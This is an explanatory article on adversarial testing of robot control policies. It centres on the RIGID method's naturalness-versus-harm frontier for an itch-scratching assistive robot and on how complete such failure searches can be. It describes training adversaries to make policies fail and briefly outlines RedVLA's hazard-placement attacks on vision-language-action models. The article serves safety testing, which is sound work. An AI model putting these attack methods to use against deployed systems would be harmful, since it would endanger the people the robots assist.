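# Automated search and human stress-testing for failures of a control policy, and how to check that the failures found are complete

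## What a failure frontier is, and what "complete" can mean

A control policy is the rule by which a machine turns what it observes into its next action. In a robot, the rule is often a neural network. A training program runs many simulated attempts and adjusts the network so that actions that led to high rewards become more likely. *Assistive Gym* (Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues, 2019) presents a simulator for robots that help people with tasks such as drinking and dressing, and its control loop is typical. Ten times a second, the policy receives the position of the robot's tool, the angles of its seven joints, the force at the tool's tip, and the positions of the person's wrist, elbow and shoulder. The policy returns a small change for each joint, and the simulator computes a reward. Each policy went through 50,000 of these trials in training.

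Testers search for failures because nobody can tell from reading such a network what it will do when a person moves in a way that training never covered. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) uses "failure" to mean any violation of a stated safety property, such as "the robot never presses on the person's face". One recorded counterexample refutes such a property. A property that says something good will eventually happen is harder to refute, because the robot might have managed it a moment after the recording ended. Adding a deadline, as in "reaches the itch within 100 steps", makes it as easy to test as "never presses on the face".

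The search should happen before deployment, because otherwise the people the robot touches will be the ones who discover its failures. Simulation also makes the search fast. Erickson and colleagues estimate that it can run thousands of trials in a few hours, but these trials don't prove that a policy has no failures. Formal verification, which reasons mathematically over every possible run of a system, can prove this, but it often can't handle large problems. Black-box testing, in which the tester only supplies inputs and observes the results, works on far more systems. However, Corso and colleagues point out that it might need an infinite number of samples to establish that failures are absent. A tester who has found forty failures in a week of searching therefore still has to ask which failures the search missed.

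### A robot that scratches an itch

*Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier* (He, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) studies that question in one task from Assistive Gym. A person with an itch on one arm sits in a chair that has a robot arm mounted on it. Only the person knows where the itch is, so the robot has to infer its location from how the person moves. In the original task, the itch could be anywhere along the right arm, but the paper limits it to the middle of the forearm or the middle of the upper arm.

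The person and the robot share one reward, which rises when the robot scratches the right place and falls when it touches the person anywhere else. The original version rewarded closeness to the itch, a force below 10 newtons and small scratching movements. It did not fully account for the robot swinging its arm and hitting the person, so He et al. added a penalty for hitting parts of the body other than the arms, and a heavier one for staying far away. The robot succeeds if it makes meaningful contact for 25 of the 100 timesteps in an episode.

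So the robot can fail by never finding the itch or by hitting the person's head on the way there. An episode could even count as a success if the robot hit the person during it. The reward combines all of this into one number, which makes it easier to search for failures but harder to decide later which ones matter.

With the simulated person it had trained beside, the robot succeeded nearly every time. A test limited to that person would have passed it.

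### Why the worst motion is a poor test

The next step is to train an adversarial human policy, a simulated person who learns to move so that the robot does badly. With no other constraint, this produces uninformative failures. The project page for *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier* describes a simulated person who learned to hide the arm where the robot could not reach it. Any robot would fail with such a person, so the failure doesn't help a tester choose between robots, and few people with an itch would behave that way. The page also describes a small jerk of the arm that sends the robot flailing and spinning. People's arms do jerk, so that failure needs fixing before anyone uses the robot.

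The two cases differ in how humanlike the motion is, so the test needs a second score. This score, naturalness, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely a motion resembles reference human motion. RIGID, the search method that He and colleagues built, takes it from a second network that learns to tell reference motion from other motion. The other score, adversarialness, also runs from 0 to 1 and measures how badly the robot performs, computed from its reward with the sign reversed.

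A tester could instead fix a minimum naturalness and look for the worst failure above it, but the minimum is hard to choose. Almost any policy breaks if it is low, while a high minimum keeps the search so close to the training data that it may find nothing of interest. This is why He and colleagues study the trade-off between naturalness and severity of failure across all levels of naturalness. *TESTNAV* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) takes much the same approach for models that handle images, text and code. In that setting, a failure is uninformative when the input is so corrupted that it no longer resembles the original, so the two scores are the drop in performance and the similarity of the corrupted input to the clean one.

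### Five behaviours and their frontier

Suppose that a search has turned up the five behaviours below. Both the motions and the numbers are invented.

| Behaviour | What the person does | Naturalness | Adversarialness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | holds the arm out and waits | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| B | jerks the forearm slightly | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| C | leans slowly towards the robot | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| D | swings the arm out wide | 0.30 | 0.80 |
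| E | hides the arm | 0.10 | 0.95 |

One behaviour Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as high on both scores and higher on at least one. B dominates C because it is higher on both, with 0.70 against 0.60 and 0.60 against 0.50. No other behaviour here dominates another. D, for instance, is worse for the robot than B but less natural, so neither dominates the other. The failure frontier is the set of found behaviours that no other found behaviour dominates, here A, B, D and E.

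The name "failure frontier" is slightly misleading, because a point on the frontier isn't necessarily a failure. The robot does its job almost perfectly in A, which is on the frontier only because nothing more natural was found. Someone still has to decide how much adversarialness counts as a failure. If the threshold is 0.40, then B, C, D and E are failures and A is not.

The area under the frontier (AUC) summarises it in one number, and He and colleagues take a lower area as a sign of a more robust policy. If we count the rectangle below and to the left of each behaviour's point, the five rectangles together cover 0.51 of the square. C's rectangle lies inside B's, so it adds nothing to the area. *The Hypervolume Indicator* (2020) discusses the general measure, which is the size of the region that a set of points dominates, for any number of scores.

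Two areas are comparable only if both testers drew the curve in the same way and searched equally hard. Joining the same four frontier points with straight lines, and extending the curve horizontally from E to the left edge, gives an area of 0.63 instead of 0.51. Under the rectangle rule, a newly found failure can only raise the area or leave it unchanged, so a less thorough search makes a policy look more robust. He and colleagues warn that even with a good search, a policy with a low area may react dangerously to some outlying human behaviour, so the tester still has to look at the whole plot.

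### Two senses of "complete"

C is no longer on the frontier or counted in the area, but the robot still fails when someone leans towards it. Whether the search was incomplete depends on which of two requirements the tester had in mind.

He and colleagues call a frontier exhaustive if no achievable behaviour lies above it, so that it encloses every failure anyone could produce. The curve through A, B, D and E encloses C, so C's absence from the curve is not a defect. A complete failure list, however, must contain every distinct kind of failure, including C. A tester could draw the frontier from a complete list that gave the scores of the worst cases of each kind, but could not recover the list from the frontier.

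Arif and colleagues could measure how much an exhaustive frontier omits because their search space was small enough to test in full. Four types of corruption at six levels each make 1,296 combinations. They ran every combination on each of four benchmarks and kept those that no other dominated. This left between 12 and 30, depending on the benchmark and the measure of likeness, or at most 2.3 per cent of the total. Much of what was left out is probably no loss, since it must include combinations that did little damage and near-copies of those on the frontier, but you cannot tell from the frontier alone which combinations these are. A frontier is also exhaustive only relative to its scores. On the image benchmark, two measures of likeness each produced a frontier of 27 combinations, but 14 of them mixed three corruptions under one measure and only 4 under the other.

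Nobody can go through all the motions of a human arm in this way. For the robot, a single behaviour above the curve would refute the claim that the search was exhaustive, but no number of behaviours below the curve would prove it.

A complete list also requires someone to decide when two failures are of the same kind. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, allow several rules for this. The most practical one counts a failure as new if the mitigations already in place would not deal with it. By that rule, B and C are different kinds if a robot that has learned to ignore jerks still presses on a person who leans in. In *Dynasto* (2026), a study of automated tests for driving software, grouping reduced roughly 200 unique failures to about 12 patterns for each system under test. Even a list of patterns may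 never be complete. Li and colleagues observe that a developer could watch a system in use for an arbitrarily long time and still not see every failure mode, so they aim instead to bound the chance that the next session brings a new one.

C matters again once engineers start making repairs. Suppose they retrain the robot until a jerk of the forearm no longer upsets it. B disappears, so nothing dominates C, and C joins the frontier. The area falls from 0.51 to 0.42, a real improvement, but the robot still fails with a fairly natural motion. *RoboCoEvo* (2026) reports something similar in robot policies that were repaired over successive rounds. In one task, the original policy failed to get a jar out of a cabinet in 51 per cent of episodes, and each round moved the policy one subtask further along, where it could meet the next difficulty. The early failure hid later ones by stopping the robot,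 not by dominating them, but in either case a team that knew only the top failure would have planned too few repairs. Some repairs also didn't work, and on one benchmark the first round lowered the failure rate for 84 of 98 failure modes.

The two kinds of completeness have different uses for someone deciding on deployment. Suppose the manager of a care home requires adversarialness to stay below 0.40 for every motion with a naturalness of 0.60 or more. An exhaustive frontier is enough to check this rule. B breaks it, so the manager doesn't deploy the robot. If the curve had stayed under 0.40 throughout that range, the manager could have approved the robot without a list of failures, because any unseen failure there would also have been mild, at least as the reward measures it. This assumes that the frontier is faithful, meaning that its naturalness scores agree with people's judgments.

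The manager who has to say no, or wants to say yes with precautions, needs the list. The engineers need it to know what to repair, and the carers need it to know what to watch for. If the engineers repaired only B, both groups would be unprepared for C.

Neither the frontier nor the list gives the number of failures to expect in a thousand uses. Corso and colleagues treat that estimate as a separate task from finding a failure or finding the most likely one. Naturalness cannot replace the estimate, because natural events, such as a sneeze during a scratch, can be rare.

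### What it would mean for a search to beat people

He and colleagues conclude from trials with novices and an expert that RIGID generates failure cases more effectively than manual effort. "More effectively" could mean worse failures at the same naturalness or more natural failures at the same level of harm, and dominance covers both. It could also mean more kinds of failure, or the same failures found with fewer resources, and the frontier measures neither. An expert who found only C would rank below a search that found B, but would still have told the engineers something they did not know.

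Studies of driving software show that a search can do much better in one of these senses and hardly better in another. In *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021), a genetic algorithm, which breeds new test cases from the most promising earlier ones, produced twice as many collisions as random testing on the same budget. The failures from both methods fell in similar ranges on the search's objectives, so the algorithm found more failures but hardly more severe ones. The number of failures is also a poor guide to their variety, so the analysis in *Dynasto* counts clusters of similar failures. Its search found up to 70 per cent more clusters than the other methods. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) combines several of these aims in a search for severe, likely and diverse failures under a limited test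 budget, and reports up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other baselines.

Cost is the hardest of the four to compare. One frontier took He and colleagues 648 CPU core-hours (54 training runs of 12 core-hours each), or under 14 hours on 48 cores. An expert in a virtual-reality headset uses far less computing but has to be paid, so which method is cheaper depends on local prices for computing and labor. It also depends on how often the policy is retrained, because each new version needs a fresh search.

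## How an automated search builds the frontier

RIGID spends most of its computing time training 54 simulated people, each of whom learns to defeat the same robot. Before training, the tester needs a robot policy to attack and a sample of motion to treat as natural.

### The robot and the reference motions

He and colleagues got both through co-optimisation. They trained a robot and a simulated person together from scratch on the itch-scratching task, using a shared reward. They used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can change a policy. After 400 rounds of 19,200 timesteps each, they froze the simulated person's policy. This frozen policy is the synthetic human, which stands in for the ordinary user from then on.

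They then trained the policy under test, a new robot policy, to assist the synthetic human. It learned mostly by copying the robot from the joint training and partly from the reward, because the copying term had ten times the weight of the reward term.

The reference motions are 40 recordings of the synthetic human with this robot, each about 15 seconds long, or ten minutes in all. "Natural" therefore means similar to how this one simulated person moves when the robot is working well. He and colleagues say that recordings of real people could replace these. Simulated people have since become more realistic. *Learning Robot Policies for Whole-Body Mobility Assistance via Dynamic Human Motion Generation* (2026) describes a simulated care recipient trained on motion-capture data, although that person cooperates with the robot and never tries to make it fail.

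### From a limit to a price

Suppose that a tester had settled on a fixed limit for how unnatural a motion may be. Let h be an adversarial human policy, R(h) the reward that the robot and h earn together, and Div(h) a measure of how far the motion of h diverges from the synthetic human's. The tester wants to

minimise R(h), subject to Div(h) ≤ δ

where δ is the limit. Choosing δ is as hard as choosing a minimum naturalness.

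He and colleagues get round this with a standard device, the Lagrangian form of the problem, which replaces the limit with a price. For a given price λ, the search has to

maximise −R(h) − λ · Div(h) + λ · δ

The last term is the same for every h, so dropping it doesn't change which h is best. That leaves negative robot reward minus λ times the divergence. There is now no limit on how unnaturally an adversarial human policy can move, but each unit of divergence has to bring at least λ units of extra harm to be worthwhile.

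The five invented behaviours from the earlier example show how the penalty on divergence works. If we measure harm by adversarialness and divergence by one minus naturalness, the totals are as follows.

| Behaviour | Total at λ = 0 | Total at λ = 1 | Total at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, holds the arm out | 0.05 | 0.00 | −0.10 |
| B, jerks the forearm | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| C, leans in | 0.50 | 0.10 | −0.70 |
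| D, swings the arm wide | 0.80 | 0.10 | −1.30 |
| E, hides the arm | 0.95 | 0.05 | −1.75 |

Hiding the arm scores best when unnaturalness isn't penalized. The jerk scores best once λ passes about 0.58, and holding the arm out scores best above 2.2. D is on the frontier, but it doesn't score best at any value of λ, because a weighted sum can miss parts of a frontier.

The same thing happens at both ends of the real scale. With λ = 0, the reward is reversed, which produces a purely adversarial person like the one who hid the arm. With a very large λ, no amount of harm can outweigh the penalty for departing from the reference, so the simulated person moves much like the synthetic human and the robot does well.

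He and colleagues advise trying these two extremes before the full sweep when applying RIGID to a new task. If the run at λ = 0 doesn't produce a person who can hurt the robot's performance, the training isn't working, and a low frontier from it would be meaningless. They also say the method doesn't suit tasks where policies are hard to train, for instance because rewards are rare.

### Measuring the divergence

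Both the adversarial human and the synthetic human are neural networks, and comparing two networks directly is difficult. RIGID compares the motions they produce instead, using the network behind the naturalness score. This network, called a discriminator, takes in a motion m and returns a number s(m). Training pushes the number towards +1 for motion from the adversarial human and towards −1 for reference motion, by minimising

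average of (s(m) − 1)² over adversarial motions + average of (s(m) + 1)² over reference motions

The derivation in the paper's appendix requires this form. The printed formula also has an exponential in the reference term. This is almost certainly a misprint, because it disappears partway through the derivation and has no counterpart in the loss it comes from. Anyone reimplementing the method should leave it out.

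The loss comes from *Least Squares Generative Adversarial Networks* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2016), which trained networks to generate images. Earlier discriminators gave the generator almost no signal about images that fell on the "real" side of the boundary but still looked little like real ones. Squared error keeps growing with distance, so the generator still gets a signal to correct such images. He and colleagues swap the labels Mao and colleagues used, +1 for real data and −1 for generated data, but this doesn't change the penalty, which is the square of s.

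Given enough data and training, the best possible discriminator has a simple form. If a motion has probability p under the adversarial human and q under the reference, then

s(m) = (p − q) / (p + q)

A motion that is equally common in the adversarial and synthetic humans' behaviour gets 0, one three times as common in the adversarial human's gets 0.5, and one the synthetic human never makes gets 1. RIGID estimates the divergence by averaging s(m)² over the adversarial human's motions, so these three would contribute values of 0, 0.25 and 1 to the average. Mao and colleagues show that minimising a closely related sum, with the reference motions included, amounts to minimising a Pearson chi-square divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

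The discriminator can't learn all this in advance, because the adversarial human keeps changing. RIGID therefore trains the two networks in turn. The adversarial human takes one PPO step towards causing more harm, under the current penalty for departing from the reference motion. The discriminator then takes one step towards separating the new motion from the reference. The robot's policy stays frozen. One run lasts 120 rounds of 4,800 timesteps, or 5,760 scratching episodes in total.

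This kind of training is known to be unstable, and some of the fixes affect what the scores mean. He and colleagues added noise to the joint positions, scaled to how much each joint usually moves, and reduced it as training went on. They also gave the reference motions four times the weight of the adversarial ones, to stop the discriminator from fitting the adversarial motion too closely and collapsing early. If those weights multiply the two terms of the loss, the ideal output for a motion that is equally common in both becomes −0.6 instead of 0. The plotted naturalness score is the share of a policy's motions with an output below 0. With ideal training, a motion would therefore count as natural unless it was at least four times as common in the adversarial human's behaviour as in the reference. This is a generous standard, and changing the weights would move every point on the plot.

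The discriminator also scores each moment separately, so it cannot detect when ordinary poses occur in a strange order. He et al. say this is why the failures RIGID finds mainly concern where the person's body is, and that a measure covering time could uncover subtler ones.

### Choosing which prices to try

Each run gives one adversarial human policy, which is one point on the plot. To get a curve, RIGID repeats the training for many values of λ. He and colleagues varied λ from 0.00001 to 10. This range depends on the units of the reward and the divergence, so another task would need its own.

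In the opening round, the values are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. With six values, they are roughly 0.00001, 0.00016, 0.0025, 0.04, 0.63 and 10, each about 16 times the one before. Gaps that wide are a problem because, as He and colleagues found, the motion often switches abruptly from one way of moving to another as the value rises, and naturalness then jumps. In the invented example, naturalness rises from 0.10 to 0.70 when the jerk replaces the hidden arm.

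The refinement rule places the next round's values where the largest of these jumps occurs. If naturalness rises most between λ = 0.04 and λ = 0.63, the next six values span that interval, each about 1.7 times the one before. If the third round again narrows to the interval between two neighbouring values, the ratio falls to about 1.12.

Naturalness rises noisily with λ, so a run with a higher λ can end up less natural than its neighbour by chance in training. To find the largest jump despite this noise, the rule sorts the runs by λ and, at each place in the list, takes the lowest naturalness in a short window up to that point and the highest in a short window from that point on. It picks the place with the widest gap between the two, and the values of λ that produced the low and the high become the new limits.

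He and colleagues kept a separate history for each of three random seeds, the numbers that fix a training run's random choices. For each seed, they tried six values in each of three rounds, which gives the 54 runs. They plotted all the resulting policies and joined the outermost points to form the frontier. A run that trains badly usually falls below the frontier and doesn't affect it, as long as another run did better at a similar level of naturalness. If none did, the frontier is too low there.

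The rule depends only on naturalness, so it adds no runs where adversarialness changes steeply but naturalness barely changes. Three rounds also allow only two refinements per seed, so if a policy's behaviour changes abruptly in several places, the search will pass over some of those changes without adding runs in between.

The sweep is also wasteful because it trains a new adversarial human from scratch for every value of λ. He and colleagues suggest adapting one trained adversary instead. Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025) used a related approach for driving software in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*. They criticize fixed weights because each trained model is limited to a single point on the trade-off, and moving it requires retraining.

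Nie and colleagues start with a network that generates plausible paths for other vehicles and fine-tune two copies of it, one mainly to cause failures and the other mainly to stay realistic. They then blend the two by taking a weighted average of their parameters, for example 30 per cent of one and 70 per cent of the other. The blends need no further training, and varying the proportion from 0 to 100 per cent gives a continuous range of behaviour. This relies on the blended networks behaving sensibly, which Nie and colleagues support with theory and driving experiments. Anyone applying the method to a simulated patient would have to check that assumption again.

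Nie and colleagues also treat some faults as disqualifying, so a path that leaves the road or goes through a building always ranks below one that doesn't. RIGID gives every motion the simulator allows a finite penalty, so a motion that no real patient could make still appears on the plot if it does enough harm, although with a low naturalness score.

### Four robot policies compared

For an ordinarily trained robot, the search found many failures in the middle of the plot, at naturalness between 0.4 and 0.8. He and colleagues then compared that robot with three others by the area under each robot's frontier.

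| Robot policy | AUC (lower is read as more robust) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla RL | 0.630 | 1.0 |
| Population-trained | 0.584 | 0.83 |
| PALM | 0.668 | 0.95 |
| Retrained on found failures | 0.473 | 1.0 |

Because the naturalness scale runs from 0 to 1, the area under the frontier equals its average height. The vanilla robot, trained by ordinary reinforcement learning with one synthetic human, never failed with that human. Yet the worst behaviours RIGID found for it had an average adversarialness of 0.63 across all levels of naturalness.

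The population-trained robot learned with three simulated people instead of one. They had started from different random seeds and had come to move differently. He et al. took the idea from Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, who tried it in two simple competitive games. In one, a form of laser tag, an attacker needed more practice to start beating players trained against 20 to 80 opponents than players trained against copies of themselves. Three people make a very small population by that standard, but in the other game, having more than two opponents brought no significant improvement. Training the scratching robot with three simulated people lowered the area by 7 per cent and success by 17 points.

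*Learning Representations that Enable Generalization in Assistive Tasks* (He, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) introduced PALM to help users unlike those in training. A PALM robot compresses the person's recent movements into a few numbers and acts on those numbers. It learns how to compress the movements by predicting what the person will do next. In one test, the training population had itches in three quarters of the arm area, the test population had them in the remaining quarter, and nobody in either group was trying to make the robot fail.

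He and colleagues write that the existing robustness methods improve on vanilla RL in AUC, and that PALM, like population training, gains robustness but assists less well. Their table doesn't match this. It gives PALM an area of 0.668 against vanilla RL's 0.630, which is 6 per cent worse, and a lower success rate, so on these figures PALM assists less well without being more robust. Either the number or the sentence is wrong, and the paper doesn't give enough information to tell which. Until someone reruns the comparison, it is safest to cite the figure together with the conflict and to draw no conclusion about PALM.

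If the figure is right, the reason may be that a robot that relies on a person's movements to work out what they need can be misled by those movements. In Czempin and Gleave's second game, one player knew which of two landmarks was the real target and the other had to infer it by watching. Attacks by the informed player were much stronger, and Czempin and Gleave conjectured that this player could use its movements to fool the other. Every robot in the scratching task has to infer where the itch is, but PALM builds its whole policy around such inferences. Nobody has tested this explanation on PALM, and noise would explain the figure just as well.

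He and colleagues report one area for each method, with no range across repeated training runs. They also plotted two vanilla robots that differed only in random seed, and these had different frontiers and areas. A gap of 0.04 or 0.05 between methods could therefore be mostly chance, so neither the population robot's small gain nor PALM's small loss supports a ranking. The retrained robot's lead of 0.157 over vanilla RL is harder to attribute to chance, but it has another problem.

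### Training on the failures the search found

To make the retrained robot, He et al. computed the vanilla robot's frontier and picked by hand, from the adversarial humans with naturalness between 0.2 and 0.8, those that left the robot with the lowest reward. They then resumed the vanilla robot's training. The robot met one of these adversaries in 15 per cent of the training and the synthetic human, as before, in the rest. The area fell by a quarter and the success rate stayed at 1.0.

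This is good evidence that the failures were repairable. It also shows that the robot could learn to cope with them without getting worse at its ordinary job, which population training didn't manage. It is weak evidence of general robustness, because the same method supplied the training failures and produced the score. The training failures were selected as the most harmful behaviours across the middle 60 per cent of the naturalness scale, which is also what the area measures. Neither PALM nor the population-trained robot had trained against any of RIGID's adversaries. He and colleagues don't present this as an equal contest. They call the retrained robot an "oracle", the usual word for a method with information that a fair competitor would lack.

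To draw a frontier for the retrained robot, RIGID has to attack it again with adversaries that adapt to its new behaviour, so a low area can't come merely from memorising the old adversaries. Defences often fail against such new attacks. Czempin and Gleave describe an earlier attempt, by Gleave and others, to harden a game-playing policy by training it further against one finished adversary. The hardened policy beat that adversary but lost when the attackers repeated their training against it, and it also played worse against normal opponents. In another study they cite, the researchers never attacked the hardened policy.

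The retrained robot has passed a harder test than that, but the fresh adversaries are only partly new. They optimize the same reward, use the same memoryless discriminator and the same kind of recordings to measure naturalness, and come from the same sweep of λ. If a failure depends on the timing of a movement, RIGID may miss it both when it finds failures for retraining and when it scores the result. The area would then be just as low even though the failure remained.

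*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) illustrates how narrow a repair can be. In its example, a robot learns to walk east while an adversary blows wind from one side. The robot learns to lean into the wind, and the leaning may make it unstable once the wind stops. In the paper's experiments with simulated walking and hopping robots, policies trained against a single adversary were highly exploitable by new ones, while policies trained against a population of adversaries were more robust. The scratching robot trained with several selected failures, which should help, but they all came from attacks on one vanilla robot.

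Go-playing programs show that the problem can persist even when the weakness is known. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences for programs far stronger than any human player: training on hand-built positions that contained a known attack, alternating repeatedly between new attacks and new training, and changing the network's architecture. Some of these stopped the attacks already discovered, but none withstood newly trained adversaries. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variants of the old one. A scratching robot that has learned to cope with the jerks in its training set could likewise fail on different ones.

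A better test would score the retrained robot with something that had no part in choosing its training failures. Vinitsky and colleagues did this by tuning their method on one set of simulated conditions and reporting results on eight held-back conditions, with changes to friction and mass that their adversaries could not produce. For assistive robots, *Assistax* (Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues, 2025) provides a faster simulator in which testers train a varied population of simulated people and withhold some for the final evaluation. These withheld people aren't adversarial, so they would show whether the benefits of retraining carry over to unfamiliar users, but not how well the robot would withstand a determined attack. A different search or a person trying to break the robot could test that. In the study by He and colleagues, an expert attacked vanilla robots but not the retrained one.

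## How a search can miss failures, and how to widen it

A search gives only a lower bound on how badly a policy can fail, because it may have missed worse behaviour. Suppose a search finds a simulated person's motion with a naturalness of 0.70 and an adversarialness of 0.60. The true frontier at 0.70 is then at least 0.60, but it could be 0.90. The same holds at every level of naturalness, so the curve from a search lies on or below the true frontier, and its AUC is at most the true AUC.

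Even this lower bound may be too high. Each policy's adversarialness is an average over a limited number of episodes, and the frontier keeps the policies that scored highest, some of which will have done so by luck. A tester should rerun the frontier policies in fresh episodes and plot the new scores.

### How far short a search can fall

Game theory has a precise version of this problem. A game-playing policy's exploitability is roughly how much it loses to the best possible opponent. Nobody can compute that opponent for a large game such as two-player no-limit poker, which has around 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) froze the policy and trained an opponent to beat it, much as RIGID freezes the robot and trains a person. The amount the trained opponent wins is a lower bound on exploitability.

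The exploitability of a few very simple poker strategies can be calculated exactly, so Timbers and colleagues could measure how much of it their trained opponent missed. They compared this opponent with an older method, local best response, which looks only a short way ahead and relies on a rule of thumb written for poker. The figures are in big blinds (a standard compulsory bet) per game.

| Strategy under attack | True exploitability | Found by trained opponent | Found by local best response |
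|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always calls | 2.33 | 1.61 | 2.31 |
| Plays at random | 8.80 | 8.71 | 5.69 |

The older method does well against the player who always calls because its rule of thumb assumes the opponent will always call. It doesn't plan several steps ahead, which is necessary to beat random play. Each search missed about a third of the exploitability in a case where the other found nearly all of it. A tester who ran both could take the higher figure in each row, which is still a lower bound, and would then have at least 98.9 per cent of the true value for all three strategies.

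The table also shows that ranking policies by what one search finds can mislead. Judged by the trained opponent alone, always calling looks 7 per cent more exploitable than always folding, but the true difference is 55 per cent. Two robots with similar AUCs could differ just as much if the search falls further short on one than on the other.

In chess, the same method found a way to beat a program trained for 50,000 steps but found none against versions trained for 100,000 or more. Timbers and colleagues attribute this to a lack of signal, because an opponent that starts from random play and never wins has nothing to learn from. The failed search therefore does not show that those versions were robust. The program was also not especially strong, since at its best it could beat level 5 of Stockfish, a standard chess program, but no higher level.

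In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), trained opponents won about 1.0 units per round against an early version of Solly, a program that plays Liar's Poker, but only about 0.25 against later versions. Solly had probably improved, but opponents that had trouble learning would have produced the same drop. The paper treats the figure as a lower bound on what an optimal opponent could win.

Testers can partly address this by recording how the worst result grows with effort. In Go, the opponent that Timbers and colleagues trained always found a winning exploit, but it took much longer when the program under attack could search more before each move. For a scratching robot, a tester could plot the AUC after every 10 of the 54 runs. If the AUC is still rising at the end, the search was too short. If it has levelled off, the search may have finished, or it may be stuck, as it was in chess.

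### Frontier points that no price selects

More runs don't help with a behaviour that the objective can never prefer. RIGID looks for the highest value of harm minus λ times unnaturalness. Consider three new invented behaviours, written as (naturalness, adversarialness): X at (0.9, 0.1), Y at (0.5, 0.4) and Z at (0.1, 0.9). None dominates another, so all three are on the frontier. If we again measure unnaturalness as one minus naturalness, their totals are

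X: 0.1 − 0.1λ

Y: 0.4 − 0.5λ

Z: 0.9 − 0.9λ

Y does at least as well as X only if λ is 0.75 or less, and at least as well as Z only if λ is 1.25 or more. No λ meets both conditions, so Y never wins. At λ = 1, for instance, X and Z both score 0 and Y scores −0.1. D, the wide swing of the arm in the earlier example, lost at every value of λ for the same reason.

RIGID's refinement rule would not find Y. Naturalness jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 as λ passes 1, so the rule would try more values of λ near 1, but every well-trained run would still end at X or Z. A badly trained run might end at Y by accident, and Y would then appear on the plot, since RIGID plots every run. The gap also has to exist in the quantities that RIGID optimises, reward and the squared discriminator output. The plotted naturalness is on a different scale, so a dent in the plotted curve doesn't prove that the search skipped something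 there.

The effect of omitting Y depends on how the tester draws the curve. Under the rectangle rule, leaving out Y reduces the area from 0.29 to 0.17, which would make the robot look much safer than it is. If the tester instead joins X to Z with a straight line, the line passes through (0.5, 0.5), above Y, so the curve encloses Y even though the search never found it.

If we allow mixed policies, a simulated person can reach that midpoint by tossing a coin before each episode and behaving like X on heads and like Z on tails. If both scores are averages over episodes, this person scores (0.5, 0.5) and dominates Y. Y is then no longer on the frontier, so the weighted sum has not missed a frontier behaviour. But the mixture contains only the motions of X and Z. Half its episodes are natural and almost harmless, and the other half are harmful and strange. Y is a fairly natural motion that does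 moderate harm every time, and an engineer who had repaired the robot against X and Z would have no reason to expect it to handle Y.

The tester can find Y by returning to a limit on naturalness instead of adding the two scores together. Y is the most harmful behaviour with a naturalness of at least 0.5, so a search with that limit would select it, and repeating the search at many limits would trace the whole frontier. The tester can also select candidates by dominance, which avoids adding the scores too. Arif and colleagues used this method on corrupted inputs. They had tested every combination, so they knew the true frontier and could measure how much of it each search had found as it used up its test budget. Where the frontier was broad, selection by dominance scored 0.704 on this measure, against 0.557 for a greedy search on a single combined score and 0.510 for testing combinations in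 random order.

### Changing what counts as natural

He and colleagues write that the frontier exists but that their method can only approximate it, because the optimisation is partly random and doesn't always reach the best solution. A simple check is to draw a separate frontier for each of the three random seeds before merging them. If the three differ a lot, 18 runs per seed weren't enough. If they agree, the search is at least repeatable, although all three could miss the same solutions.

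The discriminator creates one such blind spot because it has no memory. According to He and colleagues, the important features for judging a scratching motion are poses, velocities and contact forces. A discriminator that takes velocities as input can distinguish a fast arm from a slow one at a given moment, but it can't detect that the person stopped for three seconds halfway, or reached out, withdrew and reached out again. It also doesn't score a motion higher for having ordinary timing, so nothing steers the search towards failures that depend on a natural hesitation. A measure covering time, which He and colleagues suggest as a remedy, would make the adversaries harder to train.

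Some evidence suggests that failures that unfold over time are harder to trigger, even when a tester is looking for them. *RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six vision-language-action models, which are large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Its method puts a hazardous object in the scene and moves it closer to the path of the robot's gripper, for up to ten rounds, until a chosen unsafe behaviour occurs. On average, the method succeeded in over 95 per cent of trials when a single moment was enough to count as unsafe, 88.9 per cent when harm had to build up, and 66.1 per cent when one event had to come before another. Part of the gap arises because some of the models are weak at the tasks themselves. One completed only 53.7 per cent of a set of long tasks with no hazard present, and a robot that never reaches the first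 event cannot reach the second. Still, the *RedVLA* testers knew in advance which sequence they wanted to trigger, whereas RIGID has to come across one.

He and colleagues also tried replacing the discriminator altogether, with a measure called maximum mean discrepancy. It describes each motion by a set of features, averages the features over the adversarial motions and over the reference motions, and takes the distance between the two averages:

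MMD² = ‖average features of adversarial motions − average features of reference motions‖²

This measure is calculated directly, so there is no second network to train. They reran the search with it and plotted the results on the original axes, with naturalness still scored by the discriminator. In some scenarios the new search was worse than the old one at finding natural failures, but the comparison favours the old search because it had trained against the same kind of score the plot uses. The new search also found scenarios that the old one had not.

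This is the most direct evidence in the paper that RIGID's main search missed failures, so its failure list is incomplete. It would also show that the frontier isn't exhaustive, but only if one of the new scenarios lay above the old curve. He and colleagues don't discuss whether any did, or report how many new scenarios there were. They suggest that several measures together may do better than any one. A second full sweep would at most double the computing time, which seems acceptable for a robot that will touch people.

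### Keeping the worst failure in each region

Quality diversity search, another way to widen the search, divides the possible behaviours or situations into many regions and keeps the worst failure found in each. It therefore keeps the first failure it finds in a region, even if it has already found worse ones elsewhere. He and colleagues mention these methods as a way to speed up RIGID, but they would also help with the gap above. If the regions were bands of naturalness, the search would keep Y as the worst behaviour in the band around 0.5.

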